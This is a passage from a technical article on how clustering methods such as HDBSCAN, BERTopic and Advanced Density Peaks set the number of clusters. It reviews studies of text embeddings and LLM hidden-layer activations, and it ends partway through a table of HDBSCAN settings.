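### Two counts that take the place of K

HDBSCAN has a scale, but the analyst sets it in numbers of points instead of distances. The second setting, besides the minimum cluster size, is the neighbour count $k$, which software usually calls min_samples. Here are the results for the nine points under different settings:

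| Minimum cluster size | Neighbour count | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 13} |
| 4 | 2 | The same two |
| 5 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 3 | The same two |
| 3 | 4 | None |

With a minimum cluster size of 5, HDBSCAN no longer counts the separation of the two groups as a split, because each group has only four points. This leaves no splits, and since HDBSCAN by default never selects the whole dataset as a cluster, it labels all nine points as noise.

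The result in the last row has a different cause. Each point has only three others in its own group, so its fourth-nearest neighbour is always outside the group. This makes the core distances so large that 3, 10 and 13 join before 3 joins 2, and the gap between the groups disappears from the hierarchy. *Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies* (2017) calls the neighbour count a smoothing factor that can affect whether a cluster appears at all. According to *FISHDBC* (2019), HDBSCAN's inventors suggested making the two settings equal, and many analysts never set the neighbour count separately.

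Theory gives some guidance on choosing the neighbour count $k$, but it is little help with raw activations. McInnes and Healy cite a proof that a closely related method converges on Hartigan's tree if $k$ grows roughly as $d\log N$, for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 58 neighbours for 100,000 points in five dimensions. For the same number of points in the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-20b's activations, it is about 33,000, a third of the data. With that many neighbours, smaller groups would tend to become hard to distinguish from the points around them.

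Since the settings are counts, the result also depends on the sample size. If each group in the example had eight points instead of four, HDBSCAN would find both with a minimum cluster size of 5. With a fixed minimum, HDBSCAN can detect groups that make up a smaller share of the data as the analyst collects more of it. If the minimum is instead a fixed share of the data, HDBSCAN never finds a group below that share, however much data there is.

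HDBSCAN does not take K as an input, but its minimum cluster size and neighbour count set the scale that determines how many clusters it finds. A report that HDBSCAN found 18 clusters is incomplete without both settings, and ideally also shows how the number changes as they vary.

### The case for HDBSCAN

Defenders of HDBSCAN can reply that it's better to choose a minimum cluster size than to choose K. An analyst can decide before seeing any results that a topic with fewer than 50 posts is too small to matter, but it's much harder to say in advance that a collection has 18 topics. The same minimum can also give different numbers of clusters in different datasets, so the number of clusters contains some information about the data.

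McInnes and Healy use "clustering" only for finding groups in the data, and call it "partitioning" when a method must assign every point. For exploratory analysis, they want an algorithm's output to show when the data have no clear clusters, which k-means doesn't do. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which classifies economists' texts, similarly uses HDBSCAN because it can leave some documents as noise instead of forcing each one into a group.

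The nine-point example illustrates these advantages. K-means with K = 3 would make the lone point at 20 a cluster, while HDBSCAN leaves it unassigned. But choosing HDBSCAN's settings may take more judgment than the defence implies. McInnes and Healy describe the settings as intuitive and fairly robust, yet they tuned them by hand for the figure that compares HDBSCAN favourably with k-means.

HDBSCAN can also find clusters in data that has none. Suppose we draw 1,000 points at random from the evenly spread line and run HDBSCAN with $k=1$ and a minimum cluster size of 5. The links in the spanning tree are then the gaps between neighbouring points, and HDBSCAN removes the largest gap first. Each of the 999 gaps is equally likely to be the largest, and 991 of them have at least five points on each side. So in more than 99% of samples, the first split produces two groups large enough to count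 as clusters. The default setting doesn't allow the whole dataset to be a single cluster, so HDBSCAN then returns two or more. A larger neighbour count smooths out some chance gaps but may not remove them all.

### BERTopic

Researchers who use HDBSCAN on text often do so through BERTopic, a topic-discovery tool that Grootendorst introduced in 2022. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, describe its four stages:

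1. An embedding model turns each document into a vector.
2. UMAP, with the distortions described earlier, reduces the vectors to a few dimensions.
3. HDBSCAN groups the reduced vectors and marks the rest as outliers.
4. A word score picks out keywords for each group.

The word score is called c-TF-IDF. For word $x$ in cluster $c$ it is

$$W_{x,c}=\mathrm{tf}_{x,c}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{A}{f_x}\right),$$

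where $\mathrm{tf}_{x,c}$ is the word's frequency in the cluster, $f_x$ is its frequency across all clusters and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores high if it is common in one cluster and rare elsewhere. Like the cluster labels discussed earlier, sensible keywords are weak evidence that a group has a real border.

Researchers can also reintroduce a preferred number of topics through later choices. Bhandarkar and colleagues used BERTopic on conversations between people and language models. They credit HDBSCAN with finding the optimal number of clusters automatically, but they also experimented with the number of topics and chose a configuration that gave 30.

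The clustering stage can be replaced. Woodbridge, Seba and colleagues (2025) compared HDBSCAN with k-means on 212 passages from university AI policies in *Topic Discovery and Classification for Responsible Generative AI Adaptation in Higher Education*. They raised the minimum cluster size for HDBSCAN and K for k-means, looking for the value of each that gave the best coherence, a score of how well a topic's keywords go together. In this procedure, the minimum cluster size plays the same role as K. The best score, 0.73, came from k-means with K = 70, or about three passages per cluster. Experts then condensed the output into eight policy categories.

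### Six clusters in 270,000 documents

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (Yüce, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied BERTopic to about 270,000 Reddit posts and comments about AI in education. The minimum cluster size was 541, a five-hundredth of the number of documents. HDBSCAN found six clusters and left 3,956 documents, or 1.5%, as outliers. The six may include the outlier group, since BERTopic produced only five topics.

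The researchers ran the pipeline six times, requesting between 10 and 15 topics. Five of the runs gave identical results, and the researchers describe the six clusters as natural. But BERTopic uses the requested number only to merge clusters that HDBSCAN has already formed, so requesting 15 topics cannot produce more than the six it found. This makes the repeated runs a weak test of whether six is the right number. Varying the minimum of 541 would have tested this better.

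The remaining run, with the same minimum, gave 12 clusters and 14,015 outliers. The requested number shouldn't affect the clustering, so something else must have differed, perhaps the UMAP layout. This run's keywords were slightly less coherent, but at least some of its finer groups were recognisable and seem worth having, including posts about overuse of the em dash and posts in which "LLM" means a law degree.

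Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that a large minimum cluster size leaves only the most prominent groups. Their main analysis uses 18 topics from LDA, the standard statistical topic model, and treats BERTopic's topics as supporting evidence for the broadest themes. This seems reasonable, because the six clusters are evidence of a few large concentrations of documents in the reduced embedding space rather than a count of the themes people discuss.

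*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* used a similar pipeline but got very different results. It analysed 289,658 English posts from a social network for AI agents, with the same embedding model and the same number of UMAP dimensions and neighbours. Its minimum cluster size was 50, whereas the Reddit rule would have given 579. HDBSCAN left 49.9% of the posts as outliers, and the study found 793 topics. The two studies clustered different texts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the minimum cluster size, but the elevenfold difference in that setting probably explains much of the difference in results.

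### Eighteen topics from the bottom of the ranking

*Just the Facts* is more informative because it varied the setting on the same data. The researchers reduced the embeddings of 2,188 participants' conspiracy beliefs to 30 principal components, which kept 48% of the variance, and did not use UMAP before clustering. They ran HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 10 to 25 and ranked the 16 results with a score that favoured 8 to 12 topics. These are five of the results:

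| Minimum cluster size | Clusters | Noise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 40.9% | 16 |
| 15 | 13 | 42.6% | 9 |
| 18 | 12 | 44.8% | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 47.7% | 4 |
| 25 | 9 | 49.8% | 8 |

The number of clusters halves as the minimum cluster size rises from 10 to 25. Raising the minimum does more than remove the clusters that are too small. Of the 18 clusters found at the lowest setting, 14 have at least 18 members, but HDBSCAN finds only 12 clusters when the minimum is 18.

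The researchers chose the 18-cluster result, which ranked last, because they found that the higher-ranked results merged distinct themes, such as chemtrails and mass surveillance, into broad clusters. The choice is defensible and they report it openly, but it means their own view of which themes are distinct set the granularity. The chemtrails cluster has exactly 10 members, so it could not have existed with a minimum cluster size above 10.

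The choice seems to matter little for the study's findings. Among participants who received factual counterarguments, belief fell by different amounts for different topics, and the retained topics ranked similarly by the size of this drop across results with 8 to 12 topics. An analyst who wants to know whether conclusions depend on the scale can repeat the main analysis at several settings.

### What happens to the noise

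The analyst must decide what to do with the points HDBSCAN leaves out of its clusters. *Just the Facts* kept its 895 noise points as a group called "General / Unclassified", while Bhandarkar and colleagues excluded outliers from their main analysis. Either way, the named topics describe only the texts inside clusters, which account for 59% of participants in *Just the Facts*.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* instead reassigned all of its outliers, using a BERTopic option that moves each one to the topic with the nearest centroid. HDBSCAN had left out 39.7% of the 2.4 million English comments as well as the 49.9% of posts.

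Reassigning outliers removes much of what distinguishes HDBSCAN from k-means. Every text now has a topic, and because the outliers follow the k-means assignment rule, the borders between topics in sparse regions no longer depend on density. Each topic becomes a dense core plus the scattered texts closer to that core than to any other.

In the nine-point example, a single outlier pulls a centroid beyond all four of its cluster's original members. The clusters have centroids at 1.5 and 11.5, so reassignment moves the point at 20 into the second cluster, and that cluster's recomputed centroid is 13.2.

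In the social network study, reassignment roughly doubled the average size of a post topic, from about 180 posts to about 365. The researchers then recomputed the keywords, so they also reflect posts that HDBSCAN had rejected. The headline shares, such as the 28.0% of substantive posts about science and technology, are calculated from the enlarged topics. These shares will be about right if the outliers belong to the same themes in the same proportions as the clustered posts. But HDBSCAN left the outliers out because they were not in the dense regions that define the themes.

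The study also labels a comment formulaic if its topic has a high rate of near-duplicates, and 1.35 million comments got this label. Near-duplicates have almost identical embeddings, so a comment that HDBSCAN left as noise is less likely to be one. It still gets the label, however, if reassignment to the nearest centroid puts it in such a topic.

There is some evidence that the reassigned topics are usable. Reviewers who checked 200 posts and 200 comments judged the themes and topics appropriate 89% to 95% of the time. However, their agreement beyond chance on the topics was only fair for posts and slight for comments, and a broad label can fit a text that lies far from any dense region. Reporting the domain shares and the formulaic share separately for clustered and reassigned texts would show how much the findings depend on the reassignment.

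## Density peaks and the subjects of exam questions in hidden layers

Density is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so analysts who use HDBSCAN often compress the vectors first, which can distort them. Advanced Density Peaks, an algorithm from 2021, instead keeps the original distances and adjusts the density estimate to the smaller number of dimensions that the data occupy. Doimo and colleagues used it to look for clusters in hidden layers without setting K. Their exam questions make a good test because each has a known subject.

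### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

The algorithm first estimates the data's intrinsic dimension. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two coordinates locate any point on the paper.

The distances between neighbours are enough to estimate this number. For points spread evenly along a line, the 32nd nearest neighbour is about twice as far away as the 16th. On a flat sheet it is about 1.41 times as far, because the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance. In $d$ dimensions the ratio is about $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.07 for ten dimensions and 1.04 for twenty.

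Doimo and colleagues used an estimator called Gride. Let $\mu$ be the distance from a point to its $2k$-th neighbour divided by the distance to its $k$-th neighbour. If the density is roughly constant around each point, $\mu$ has the probability density

$$L(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{d(2k-1)+1}},$$

where $B(k,k)$ is a normalising constant. The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the measured ratios most likely. For $k=1$ it is simply $d=N/\sum_i\ln\mu_i$.

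Doimo (2025) explains in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* why the choice of $k$ matters. Noise scatters points slightly in every direction, so very close neighbours make the dimension look too high, while distant neighbours lie on parts of the surface that may have curved away. On Llama-3-8B, the estimate levelled off around $k=16$ and fell for larger values, so the exam study used 16. That study's estimates mostly lie between 4 and 22, although each activation has at least 4,096 numbers.

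### From densities to a tree of peaks

The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Estimate the density at each point as $\rho_i=k/(N\omega_d r_i^d)$, where $r_i$ is the distance to the 16th neighbour, $d$ is the intrinsic dimension and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.
2. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than its 16 nearest neighbours and is not among the 16 nearest neighbours of any denser point.
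3. Put every other point in the same cluster as its nearest denser neighbour, so that a chain of points leads uphill to a peak.
4. Find the saddle between each pair of touching clusters, which is the densest point on their border.
5. Merge a peak with its neighbour if it does not rise clearly above the saddle.
6. Arrange the remaining peaks in a tree.

Step 5 is needed because a finite sample always has some chance bumps. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, an earlier study of image networks, give the rule for merging peak $\alpha$ with peak $\beta$ as

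$$\log\rho^\alpha-\log\rho^{\alpha,\beta}<2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}},$$

where $\rho^{\alpha,\beta}$ is the density at the saddle and $Z$ is a confidence level that the analyst sets. The exam study describes a t-test on the same difference, with $Z=1.6$. If it used this formula, a peak had to be about 4.8 times as dense as the saddle to survive.

Suppose three peaks, A, B and C, have densities of 20, 12 and 10. The saddle between A and B has a density of 8, the one between A and C has 2, and the one between B and C has 1. At $Z=0$, every local maximum counts as a peak, so there are three clusters. At $Z=1.6$, B merges with A because it is only 1.5 times as dense as the saddle between them, while C stays separate because it is five times as dense as its saddle with A. At $Z=4$, a peak must be about 51 times as dense as the saddle, so only one cluster is left. The analyst therefore doesn't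 choose K directly, but the number of clusters still depends on the choice of $Z$.

The tree first joins the peaks with the densest saddle between them. At $Z=0$ it joins A and B, then adds C. The height of each join is the log density of the highest peak minus the log density of the saddle, so A and B join at $\ln(20/8)\approx0.92$. For the next join, the algorithm averages the log densities of C's two saddles, which gives a height of about 2.65. Peaks that join low in the tree have only a shallow dip in density between them.

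An error in the estimated intrinsic dimension $d$ also changes the result. Because every point uses the same $k$, a peak's height above its saddle in log density is $d\ln(r_{\text{saddle}}/r_{\text{peak}})$. Overestimating $d$ by 20% therefore makes every peak 20% higher, which has the same effect on merging as lowering $Z$ by a sixth. In ten dimensions, a peak stays separate even if the distance to the 16th neighbour is only 17% longer at the saddle than at the peak.

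### Peaks that split from layer to layer in image networks

In 2020, Doimo and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to ResNet-152, a network that classifies photographs, using 90,000 images from 300 categories. The input had two main density peaks, roughly one for light images and one for dark ones. By layer 34 only one peak was left, which shows that the algorithm can report a single cluster.

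New peaks then appeared in order from general to specific. Layer 97 had two large peaks, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for single categories emerged only near the output. Between layers 142 and 152, the share of an image's neighbours that belonged to its own category rose from 0.10 to 0.72. The tree of peaks at the output placed related categories near each other.

### The exam experiment

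The 2024 study used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. Doimo and colleagues took up to 200 questions from each subject, 9,181 in all, and recorded the last token's activation at every layer of six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They put zero to five solved examples before each question. They also fine-tuned each model on about 1,100 to 1,400 other exam questions and tested it without solved examples.

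In the first half of Llama-3-8B, the algorithm found 60 to 70 peaks when the prompt contained examples and fewer than 40 when it did not. With five examples, the ARI between peaks and subjects rose from below 0.27 to 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B. In layer 4, the best layer of Llama-3-8B, 75 of 77 clusters had more than 80% of their questions from one subject. The corresponding figures are 53 of 69 for Llama-3-70B and 43 of 53 for Mistral-7B.

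The trees in the study's appendix cover all six models. Two of their ARI values are lower than those in the main text:

| Model | Exam accuracy, five examples | Clusters | ARI with subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.1% | 77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.5% | 69 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 57 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.9% | 60 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.8% | 59 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-70B | 68.8% | 56 | 0.80 |

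The Llama-3-8B tree groups related subjects. One branch covers medicine and biology, another covers philosophy, law and moral disputes, a third covers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a fourth covers computer science and machine learning. Similar groupings appear in the other models.

These scores are high for a method that doesn't use the subject labels, but Doimo and colleagues do not say whether the ARI includes every question or only the "core" points, which are dense enough to assign reliably to a cluster. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, about 60% of questions were core points when the prompt included examples, and about 20% when it didn't. If the ARI includes only core points, the 0.82 leaves out about 40% of the questions.

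### Shared examples in the prompt

The examples in the prompts could have produced the clusters. Doimo and colleagues drew them from a set with exactly five questions per subject. If the examples came from the same subject as the question being asked, as is standard for this exam, then all the five-example prompts in a subject contained the same five questions, perhaps in a different order. The last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt, so it may reflect this shared text.

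A simple calculation suggests how strong the effect could be. Suppose the last token's activation is the average of six vectors, one for each of the five examples and one for the real question, and that the vectors of different questions are unrelated. Two prompts from the same subject share their examples and differ in only one vector, while prompts from different subjects differ in all six. The typical distance between subjects would then be $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ times the distance within a subject. Each subject would form a tight cluster even though the vectors contain no information about subject.

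Several of the results fit this explanation. The agreement between clusters and subjects peaks at layer 3 or 4 of 32, early enough for the activation to be largely a blend of the words in the prompt. Five examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy only from 62.1% to 65.1%, although they changed the clusters greatly. The fine-tuned version reached almost the same accuracy, 64.8%, with an ARI of only 0.23. Llama-2-7B, the weakest model on the exam, has a higher ARI than Llama-3-70B, the strongest.

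But the tree is harder to explain by repeated text alone, because the physics and chemistry peaks are grouped together even though their prompts contain different examples. This grouping could reflect knowledge of the subjects or just shared vocabulary. Comparing the tree with one built from word counts would help distinguish these explanations.

In the runs with a single example, different questions in a subject probably received different examples, because the researchers varied the order of the examples. Repeated text could therefore split each subject into five groups, or 285 in total. The researchers report only 60 to 70 peaks for prompts with examples, which is some evidence that the peaks follow the subject more than the exact wording.

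Doimo and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second collection of about 6,700 science and reading-comprehension questions. With examples in the prompt, the ARI in Llama-3-8B's early layers again exceeded 0.8, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to MMLU. But they ran no test with examples from a different subject than the question, so the clusters could reflect the subject of the examples. A direct test would be to give each chemistry question five history examples, for instance, and check whether it clusters with chemistry or with history. Without such a test, the ARI of 0.82 is good evidence that early layers separate prompts by subject, but much weaker evidence that they separate the questions themselves.

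### What the low scores without examples imply

Runs without examples are a cleaner test of how the model sorts the questions, because their prompts share no example questions. In the main text, the ARI for these runs is about 0.25 for the two Llama 3 models and below 0.18 for the others. But the tree for Llama-3-8B has an ARI of 0.15, and one of its 34 clusters mixes 26 subjects.

A sensible grouping can still have a low ARI. If 56 subjects of equal size were clustered perfectly into seven fields of eight subjects each, the ARI would be about 0.20. The actual clusters are less tidy, but they tend to combine related subjects. For example, one contains American, European and world history, and another high-school and college chemistry.

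Nearby questions can also share a subject without the subject having its own density peak. Doimo found something similar in Image GPT, a model that learns to generate images without labels. Its density peaks did not correspond to image categories, but in the middle layers an image's nearest neighbours tended to belong to the same category as the image. Checking whether an exam question's nearest neighbours share its subject would show whether the subjects are mixed or only lack dips in density between them.

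The clusters that stand out may partly reflect the questions' format. At $Z=4$, where only the highest peaks survive, moral scenarios and professional medicine still have their own clusters. In MMLU, the questions on moral scenarios all follow one template, and many of the medical ones describe a patient. A model could separate these questions from the rest without representing ethics or medicine as subjects.

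Doimo and colleagues suggest that more accurate models organise questions more by subject even without examples. Llama-2-70B doesn't seem to fit this pattern. Its accuracy without examples is 65.5%, higher than Llama-3-8B's 62.1%, but they appear to count it among the less accurate models with an ARI below 0.18.

### How the results change with Z and k

The appendix gives trees for Llama-3-8B at three confidence levels:

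| Set-up | Z = 0 | Z = 1.6 | Z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70 clusters, ARI 0.28 | 34 clusters, ARI 0.15 | 13 clusters, ARI 0.02 |
| Five examples | 110 clusters, ARI 0.72 | 77 clusters, ARI 0.82 | 57 clusters, ARI 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned, no examples | 69 clusters, ARI 0.35 | 34 clusters, ARI 0.23 | 17 clusters, ARI 0.05 |

With five examples, the agreement with subjects hardly depends on $Z$, but the number of clusters nearly doubles when $Z$ falls from 4 to 0. Doimo and colleagues write that clusters "emerge naturally once a specific Z value is set", so the researcher still has to choose $Z$. At $Z=4$ there are 57 clusters, the same as the number of subjects, but this is a coincidence, because philosophy and several other subjects have two clusters each, while high-school and professional psychology share one.

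Without examples, the conclusion itself depends on $Z$. Strict merging puts 47 subjects, most of the exam, in one cluster, and the ARI falls almost to zero. Turning merging off raises the ARI only to 0.28, because one cluster still mixes 22 subjects. An overly strict test therefore does not fully explain the low score at the default setting.

The study varies $k$ when it estimates the intrinsic dimension, but it reports clusters only for $k=16$. A larger $k$ would smooth out small groups, since a point must be denser than all $k$ of its neighbours to be a peak. It would also make it easier for the remaining peaks to stay separate. Under the 2020 rule with $Z=1.6$, a peak must be 4.8 times as dense as the saddle to avoid being merged for $k=16$, but only 2.2 times as dense for $k=64$. The first effect would reduce the number of clusters and the second would increase it, so only new runs can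 show how the number would change. Each subject in the sample has at least 100 questions, so 16 neighbours is probably small enough to detect most subjects that have their own peak.

### Answer letters in the later layers

After about layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the number of peaks falls to between 10 and 20 in every set-up. By then the model has to choose one of four letters, and the clusters are more closely related to the answer than to the subject.

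This pattern is clearest after fine-tuning. Between layers 20 and 30 of Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters contain more than 70% of the questions, and in these clusters the most common answer letter accounts for over 90% of the points. Across all questions, the ARI between the clusters and the answers is about 0.25, compared with 0.45 in Llama-3-70B and 0.2 in Mistral-7B.

These scores may look low mainly because the models make mistakes. If four equal clusters matched a model's own answers perfectly, but the model were right 65% of the time and its errors were spread evenly over the other letters, the ARI with the correct answers would be 0.28. At 78.5% accuracy, it would be 0.51. This explanation applies only if the study scored clusters against the correct letters rather than the models' own choices, and its captions are inconsistent about which it used.

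Llama-3-8B is just as accurate with five examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning, but with the examples, the ARI between its clusters and the answers stays below 0.05, and a single cluster contains 70% of the questions. Doimo and colleagues explain that a decision boundary can separate two answers even when many activations lie close to it, so the density doesn't dip between the answers. A density-based method can therefore miss a distinction that the model uses to answer. In the more accurate Llama-3-70B, five examples were enough to produce separate peaks for the answers, with an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40.

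### Work from 2025 and 2026

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, measured intrinsic dimension in newer models. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, in more than 1,000 combinations of data and training settings. Fine-tuning hardly changed the intrinsic dimension of sentence vectors taken from layers in the lower half of the network. From about 60% of the way up, it raised the dimension sharply, and the increase lasted to the output.

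Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that density estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, but their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reached 21 at layer 16. Finding density peaks in such layers takes more data, and the number of peaks is less certain.

Other recent work looks for density peaks in text embeddings instead of activations. *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025) builds density-based trees from embeddings and reports relationships that partly support and partly challenge existing classifications of the texts. *Topeax* (2026), a topic-discovery method, reduces the embeddings to a two-dimensional map. It then estimates the density on a 100-by-100 grid, finds the local maxima and fits a Gaussian mixture with one component centred on each.

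*Topeax* gets K by counting density peaks, but it has no test like the one in step 5, and the map it uses may contain false gaps. The number of peaks also depends on how much the method smooths the density. *Topeax* uses Scott's rule, which in two dimensions makes the smoothing width proportional to $N^{-1/6}$. Going from 1,000 documents to 100,000 cuts the width by more than half, so a larger collection can show more peaks even if it covers the same topics.

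## Partitioning and density-based methods on the same data

Running k-means and HDBSCAN on the same vectors can show how much the choice of method matters. But the two methods produce different kinds of output, so a carelessly chosen score can make either one look better than it is.

### What makes a comparison fair

K-means assigns every point to a cluster, while HDBSCAN leaves some points out as noise. Those points tend to lie between groups, so excluding them raises HDBSCAN's score even when its clusters are no better.

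Take the twelve exam questions from the first section, where two clusters put ten questions in the right place and had an ARI of 0.39. Suppose a density-based method finds the same two clusters but marks the two misplaced questions as noise. Its ARI then depends on how the analyst treats those two:

| Treatment of the two noise points | Questions scored | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 | 1.00 |
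| Each counts as its own cluster | 12 | 0.69 |
| Together they count as a third cluster | 12 | 0.66 |
| Put back in their original clusters | 12 | 0.39 |

The perfect score comes with a coverage of 83%. The original clustering would also score 1.00 on those ten questions, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing which questions to score.

When most points are noise, the ARI can depend heavily on how they are counted. Suppose 600 texts belong to six equal topics, and HDBSCAN finds a pure cluster of 20 texts in each topic and labels the other 480 as noise. The ARI is 1 on the clustered texts alone, but 0.02 on all 600 if the noise counts as a seventh cluster. Common software gives every noise point the label −1, so an analyst who passes the labels unchanged to an ARI function gets 0.02.

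A fair comparison therefore reports coverage alongside accuracy and scores both methods on the same points, once on the whole dataset and once on only the points that the density-based method clustered. In the digit-image example from the section on preparation, HDBSCAN's near-perfect ARI covers only the 17% of images it clustered, while the k-means score covers all of them. The example lacks a k-means score for that 17%.

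Being given the true K is another advantage. Suppose a collection has twenty equal classes and a method splits each into ten pure clusters. Its ARI is about 0.17, because ARI penalises separating texts that share a class. A method given K = 20 avoids this penalty, even if its cluster boundaries are poor. A fair comparison should give this help to all methods or to none. HDBSCAN can't take K as an input, so the closest equivalent is to tune its settings against the labels.

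Internal indices can also favour one family's definition of a cluster. For example, suppose the data form two parallel lines of closely spaced points, each 10 long and 2 apart. A density-based method finds the two lines. K-means with K = 2 cuts both lines in half and groups the two left halves together. The Calinski–Harabasz index is about 17 times higher for the k-means result, because it compares the same squared distances that k-means minimises. An index based on density would instead favour the density-based result.

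### Reasoning sentences in gpt-oss-20b

Okcu and colleagues ran HDBSCAN and k-means on layer 15 activations from gpt-oss-20b, averaged over each of 25,000 reasoning sentences. HDBSCAN labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise, leaving only about 5,700 in clusters. K-means with K = 12 assigned every sentence to a cluster. The researchers report that HDBSCAN's clusters were better separated locally, but they chose k-means for its coverage and its Calinski–Harabasz score.

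Coverage is a good reason to choose k-means. The study follows what happens when the model commits to a move, the point after which its preferred move no longer changes. Each of the 1,276 decisions has one such point. If noise were spread evenly over the sentences, only about 290 of these points would fall in an HDBSCAN cluster. The Calinski–Harabasz score is a weaker reason because it is linked to the k-means objective, though the researchers compared it only among methods that assign every sentence to a cluster.

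The 77.1% noise share is hard to interpret because Okcu and colleagues do not report HDBSCAN's settings. Each vector still had 100 coordinates after compression, and density estimates are unreliable in that many dimensions unless the data occupy far fewer. So most sentences could lie outside any dense group, or HDBSCAN could have failed to detect the groups at those settings. The paper also gives no reason for choosing 12 clusters.

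The researchers left the k-means clusters unnamed because they had a low NMI with the reasoning labels (0.131). They report no NMI for HDBSCAN. Scoring both methods on the roughly 5,700 sentences that HDBSCAN clustered would show whether its clusters match the labels better than the k-means clusters do.

The k-means clusters were related to the model's decisions even without names. After commitment, cluster 11 became more common by 12.8 percentage points, while clusters 5 and 6 became less common by 9.8 and 7.4 points. The clusters that became more common contained more solving and answering, while those that became less common contained more reading of the grid. When sentences in cluster 11 appeared, the model already gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.933. Cluster 10 coincided with the largest average rise in that probability, about 2.5 percentage points.

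Four clusters were also more common at sentences where the preferred move changed, which made up about 4.6% of all sentences. The table gives their frequency relative to randomly shuffled events within the same decision:

| Cluster | Any change | From a best move to a worse one | From a worse move to a best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
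| 5 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.35 |

The same clusters appear in both directions, so Okcu and colleagues link them to changing a decision in general rather than to noticing a mistake.

Timing may explain part of the result for clusters 5 and 6, which are among the clusters that became less common after commitment. By definition, the preferred move never changes after commitment, and in the median decision about half of the reasoning comes after that point. If the shuffling placed events anywhere in a decision, a cluster that occurred only before commitment would appear about twice as common at changes, even if it was unrelated to them.

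The evidence for clusters 9 and 10 is better because the researchers also compared commitment sentences with sentences at matching positions. Cluster 9 accounted for 11.6% of commitment sentences and 8.4% of the position-matched sentences, and the gap was wider for cluster 10.

All of this could happen without gaps between the twelve clusters. If activations shifted gradually as the model became more certain, k-means would cut the continuum into pieces, and activations around commitment would often fall in the middle piece. Predicting commitment directly from the 100 coordinates, and checking whether cluster membership improves the prediction, would help distinguish separate clusters from a continuum.

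### Two clusters of metaphors about time

The dispute over metaphors about time concerns embeddings of model outputs. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 language models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each. They plotted the embeddings of the responses on two principal components and saw two main clusters, one of metaphors comparing time to a river and the other of metaphors comparing it to a weaver. They called this an example of an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests.

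*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested the claim on two sets of responses. The first was new and had 50 responses from each of 15 mostly newer models on each of 12 topics. The second, which Jiang and colleagues shared privately, had 2,150 responses about time from 43 models. Those 43 models are not the 25 used for the original plot.

On the shared responses, the first two principal components capture only 18% to 19% of the variance, so a plot of them leaves out most of the variation. There could still be two clusters. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds in 1,000 dimensions, the direction separating them held about 1% of the variance. According to the re-analysis, its variance results rule out two clusters only if they are tight and would dominate the variance.

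Clustering the shared responses in more dimensions gave very different counts:

| Method | Number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC, 128 dimensions | 42 |
| Mixture model with BIC, 256 dimensions | 44 |
| HDBSCAN, minimum cluster size 15 | 5, with 10.7% noise |
| Eigengap | 4 |

The counts differ tenfold on the same responses, so no single count can be taken as the number of ideas. The mixture model's count is especially doubtful because BIC can split data too finely in many dimensions, a limitation noted in the re-analysis. About 1,940 of the 2,150 responses mention a river, so many of the 42 components probably divide up the river metaphors.

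The best evidence against the two named clusters comes from the text of the responses. A language model read each response and recorded what it compared time to. A response could use several comparisons, so the shares can overlap. Of the shared responses, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Many of the weaving comparisons came from one model that answered with long lists of metaphors, and excluding that model lowers the weaving share to 1.5%. Of the new responses, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver.

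The labels seem reliable for this purpose. A separate instance of the same model labelled 100 of the shared responses without seeing the earlier labels, and in 96 of them the main comparison it identified was among those already recorded. Two instances of one model could make the same mistakes, but comparisons as different as a river and a loom are hard to confuse.

The shared responses therefore have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. It is unclear whether the original 25 models produced a larger weaver group, since the weaver's share was four times as high in the new responses as in the shared ones.

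### How HDBSCAN's settings change the count

The re-analysis also varied HDBSCAN's settings on the new responses, which makes it one of the more informative tests of the method. It ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times, with minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 100 and neighbour counts from 1 to 10. Each topic had 750 responses. The table gives the median number of clusters over the 12 topics, with the lowest and highest counts in brackets:

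| Minimum cluster size | Neighbour count 1 | Neighbour count 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 (23–40) | 10 (7–16) |
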